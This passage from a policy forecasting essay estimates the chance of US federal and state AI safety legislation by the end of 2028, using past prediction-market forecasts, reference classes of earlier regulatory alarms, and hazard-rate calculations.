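MultiState (2025), a firm that follows state legislatures, also wrongly predicted that consumer protection bills like Colorado's would dominate 2025. Those bills stalled, and safety bills like the one Newsom had vetoed came back instead.

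| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US requires reports on large training runs by 2026 | 15%, Metaculus workshop, 2023 | Yes in October 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| US limits computing power for training by 2025 | 10%, Metaculus workshop, 2023 | No |
| US or California requires licenses to train large models before 2026 | 10%, Metaculus, opened in May 2023 | No |
| US outlaws the release of dangerous frontier models by the end of 2025 | 41%, Manifold, January 2025 | No |
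| Federal law substantively regulates AI before 2026 | 1%, RAND Forecasting Initiative, final forecast | No |
| California passes an AI safety bill in 2025 | 47%, Manifold, July 2025 | Yes |
| New York has an AI safety bill in 2025 | 63%, Manifold, July 2025 | Yes, signed in December |

If the forecasts were accurate on average, the number of yes answers should be close to the sum of the probabilities, which is 1.87. There were three, which suggests that forecasters underestimated regulation, but the gap of 1.13 could easily be chance, since the standard deviation would be about 1.02 if the questions were independent. The count of three also includes Biden's reporting rule. If that counts as a no, because it didn't last until 2026, there were two yes answers, which is very close to 1.87.

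Seven questions are far too few to show whether forecasters' probabilities are accurate. If forecasters typically said 20% when the true chance was 30%, an 80% chance of detecting the error would require about 140 independent questions. The seven questions also aren't independent, since one federal law could have changed several answers at once.

Forecasts with later deadlines tend to be much higher. will_aldred and Lawrence's *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*, with a deadline of 2030, stood at 83% in October 2024. Some of these figures come from very few people. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US*, with four traders, gave a 69% chance of a safety law before 2029 but 66% before 2030. These figures can't both be right, because the later deadline includes the earlier period.

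The largest open question, with 820 forecasters, is Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. It resolves yes only if a statute or order places at least one new safety duty on private companies by the end of 2026. The probability on Manifold's copy of the question was 37% in January and 26% in May, and the Metaculus forecast was 21% in the summer, after Trump's voluntary order. Two real-money markets cover a statute alone. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* was at 32% in March, and *US enacts AI safety bill before 2027* was at about 28% in May. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, on whether Congress will override state AI laws, fell from 38% in November 2025 to 24% in March 2026. All these figures predate the September warnings.

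### The chance of a federal statute by the end of 2028

The event to forecast is a federal law, enacted by December 31, 2028, that puts at least one enforceable safety duty on developers of frontier models. A duty to test models, publish safety plans, report incidents, hire auditors or get approval before release would count. Executive orders, voluntary agreements, limits on chip exports and laws on deepfakes would not.

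A weak law would count, and so would one that overrode stronger state laws. Bullock considers the Great American AI Act the best federal safety framework proposed by July 2026, but thinks its override of state laws would make it harmful overall. A law may also have little effect once enacted. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a testing requirement is only as strong as the testing agency's capacity.

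This table combines the lags from the case histories, in months. It leaves out laws that governments had formally proposed before the alarm. A dash means the histories record no such response.

| Alarm | Start | Hearing | Guidelines | Agency rule | Statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, US | September 1973 | 19 | 33 | – | None after 63 |
| GM crops, US | May 1999 | 6 | 20 | – | 206 |
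| Drone privacy, US | April 2012 | 3 | 49 | – | None after 176 |
| Drone safety, US | January 2015 | 2 | – | 11 | 18 |
| Social media and elections, US | November 2016 | 11 | – | – | None after 118 |
| Social media and privacy, US | March 2018 | 1 | – | – | None after 102 |
| Social media and children, US | September 2021 | 1 | – | – | None after 60 |
| AI safety, US | March 2023 | 2 | 4 | 7, later revoked | None after 45 |
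| GM crops, EU | February 1999 | – | – | – | 55 |
| Social media, EU | March 2018 | – | – | – | 55 |
| Social media, UK | March 2018 | – | – | – | 67 |
| Social media, Australia | March 2018 | – | – | – | 80 |

The eight American alarms are the natural reference class, meaning the group of past cases used to estimate the chance. Congress held hearings in all eight but passed a federal statute in only two. The yearly hazard rate, h, is the number of statutes divided by the total time spent waiting for them, which was 788 months, or 65.7 years:

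h = 2 ÷ 65.7 = 0.030, or 3% a year

From early December 2026 to the end of 2028 is 2.07 years, so the chance of at least one statute is:

1 − (1 − 0.030)^2.07 = 0.06, or 6%

The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two statutes. A 95% confidence interval for the hazard rate gives a chance of anywhere from under 1% to about 21%. The estimate also depends on when the count stops. The recombinant DNA count ends in December 1978, when the NIH loosened its guidelines. Continuing it to the present would add 48 years without a statute and cut the hazard rate to less than 2%.

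The next step is to adjust for current alarm. All eight cases involved alarm, so only the unusual features of this one should raise the estimate. The most unusual feature is that leading companies are asking for rules. OpenAI was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements and contacted congressional offices on September 9, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Detailed bills are also ready, as Kingdon's theory requires. Saxena reports that one of the bills House committees approved last summer would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits.

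Voluntary measures may reduce the pressure for a law. Octagon AI describes a prediction market on whether Trump would order reviews of AI models before release. The market's price fell from 66% to 48% on May 6, the day after three companies agreed to voluntary reviews.

Tripling the odds seems reasonable, but the factor of three does not come from any study. A 6% chance is odds of 0.066, and tripling them gives 0.198, or a 17% chance.

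Party control should also change the estimate. Nearly the whole period falls within the next Congress, whose Democratic leaders can bring a bill to a vote but will still need the support of some Republican senators and probably Trump's signature. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 to account for this gives odds of 0.298, or a probability of 23%. With no adjustment for current alarm, the probability would be 9%, and if alarm multiplied the odds by six, it would be 37%.

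Another reference class adds three narrower federal laws, on sex-trafficking websites (which took 15 months), intimate deepfakes (26 months) and TikTok (about 44 months). This class is defensible because a law on frontier models would also bind few companies. But these three cases are on the list because Congress acted, so they raise the rate.

The four foreign cases, a third class, show how quickly governments act once they have decided to. But all four ended in a law, so the rate of regulation is even higher in this class. Those governments could usually pass their own bills more easily than Congress can, so the adjustment for political control should halve the odds for this class instead of raising them.

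| Reference class | Statutes | Years of waiting | Hazard rate | Chance by end of 2028 | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight American alarms | 2 | 65.7 | 3.0% | 6% | 23% |
| The same, plus three narrower laws | 5 | 72.8 | 6.9% | 14% | 42% |
| Four foreign laws | 4 | 21.4 | 18.7% | 35% | 44% |

A fair estimate is therefore about one in three, with a range of about 20% to 45%. The closest question on a forecasting platform asked whether the government would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. The forecast was 35% in August 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), and 25% that November. An executive order would have counted as a yes, so those forecasters gave a statute a lower probability than the estimate here. They made their forecasts before Mythos, the September warnings and the midterms.

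The forecast should fall as time passes without a law. A one-in-three chance over 2.07 years is equivalent to about 18% a year, so if 2027 ends with no statute and no other news, the chance of one in 2028 is about 18%. If the alarm has faded by then, the unadjusted rates of 3% to 7% a year would be a better guide.

### State laws and voluntary federal measures

The state forecast is the probability that a fourth state will enact binding safety duties for frontier developers by the end of 2028. No state enacted such duties in 2023 or 2024, but at least one did in both 2025 and 2026. That suggests a 50% chance each year, or 76% over the remaining 2.07 years (1 − 0.5^2.07). A higher estimate of about 85%, with a range of 70% to 95%, is reasonable because states can now copy three existing laws and none of the main federal bills would override stronger state laws.

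The chance for any one state is far lower. Three laws in about 185 state-years is a rate of 1.6% a year, which gives a typical state roughly a 3% chance by the end of 2028. The estimate should be much higher for a state where a bill has already passed one chamber. The modest laws that CSIS found successful are also a poor guide to the chances of a state licensing system.

The chance of a non-binding federal measure by the end of 2028, such as new guidelines or another voluntary agreement on frontier models, is at least 95%. Such measures came in two of the last four years, counting only the White House commitments of 2023 and the framework of June 2026, which Liu (2026) calls the first federal review framework for frontier models. That rate again gives 76%, but the chance is higher because agencies don't need Congress to issue them and the administration already has a program to extend.
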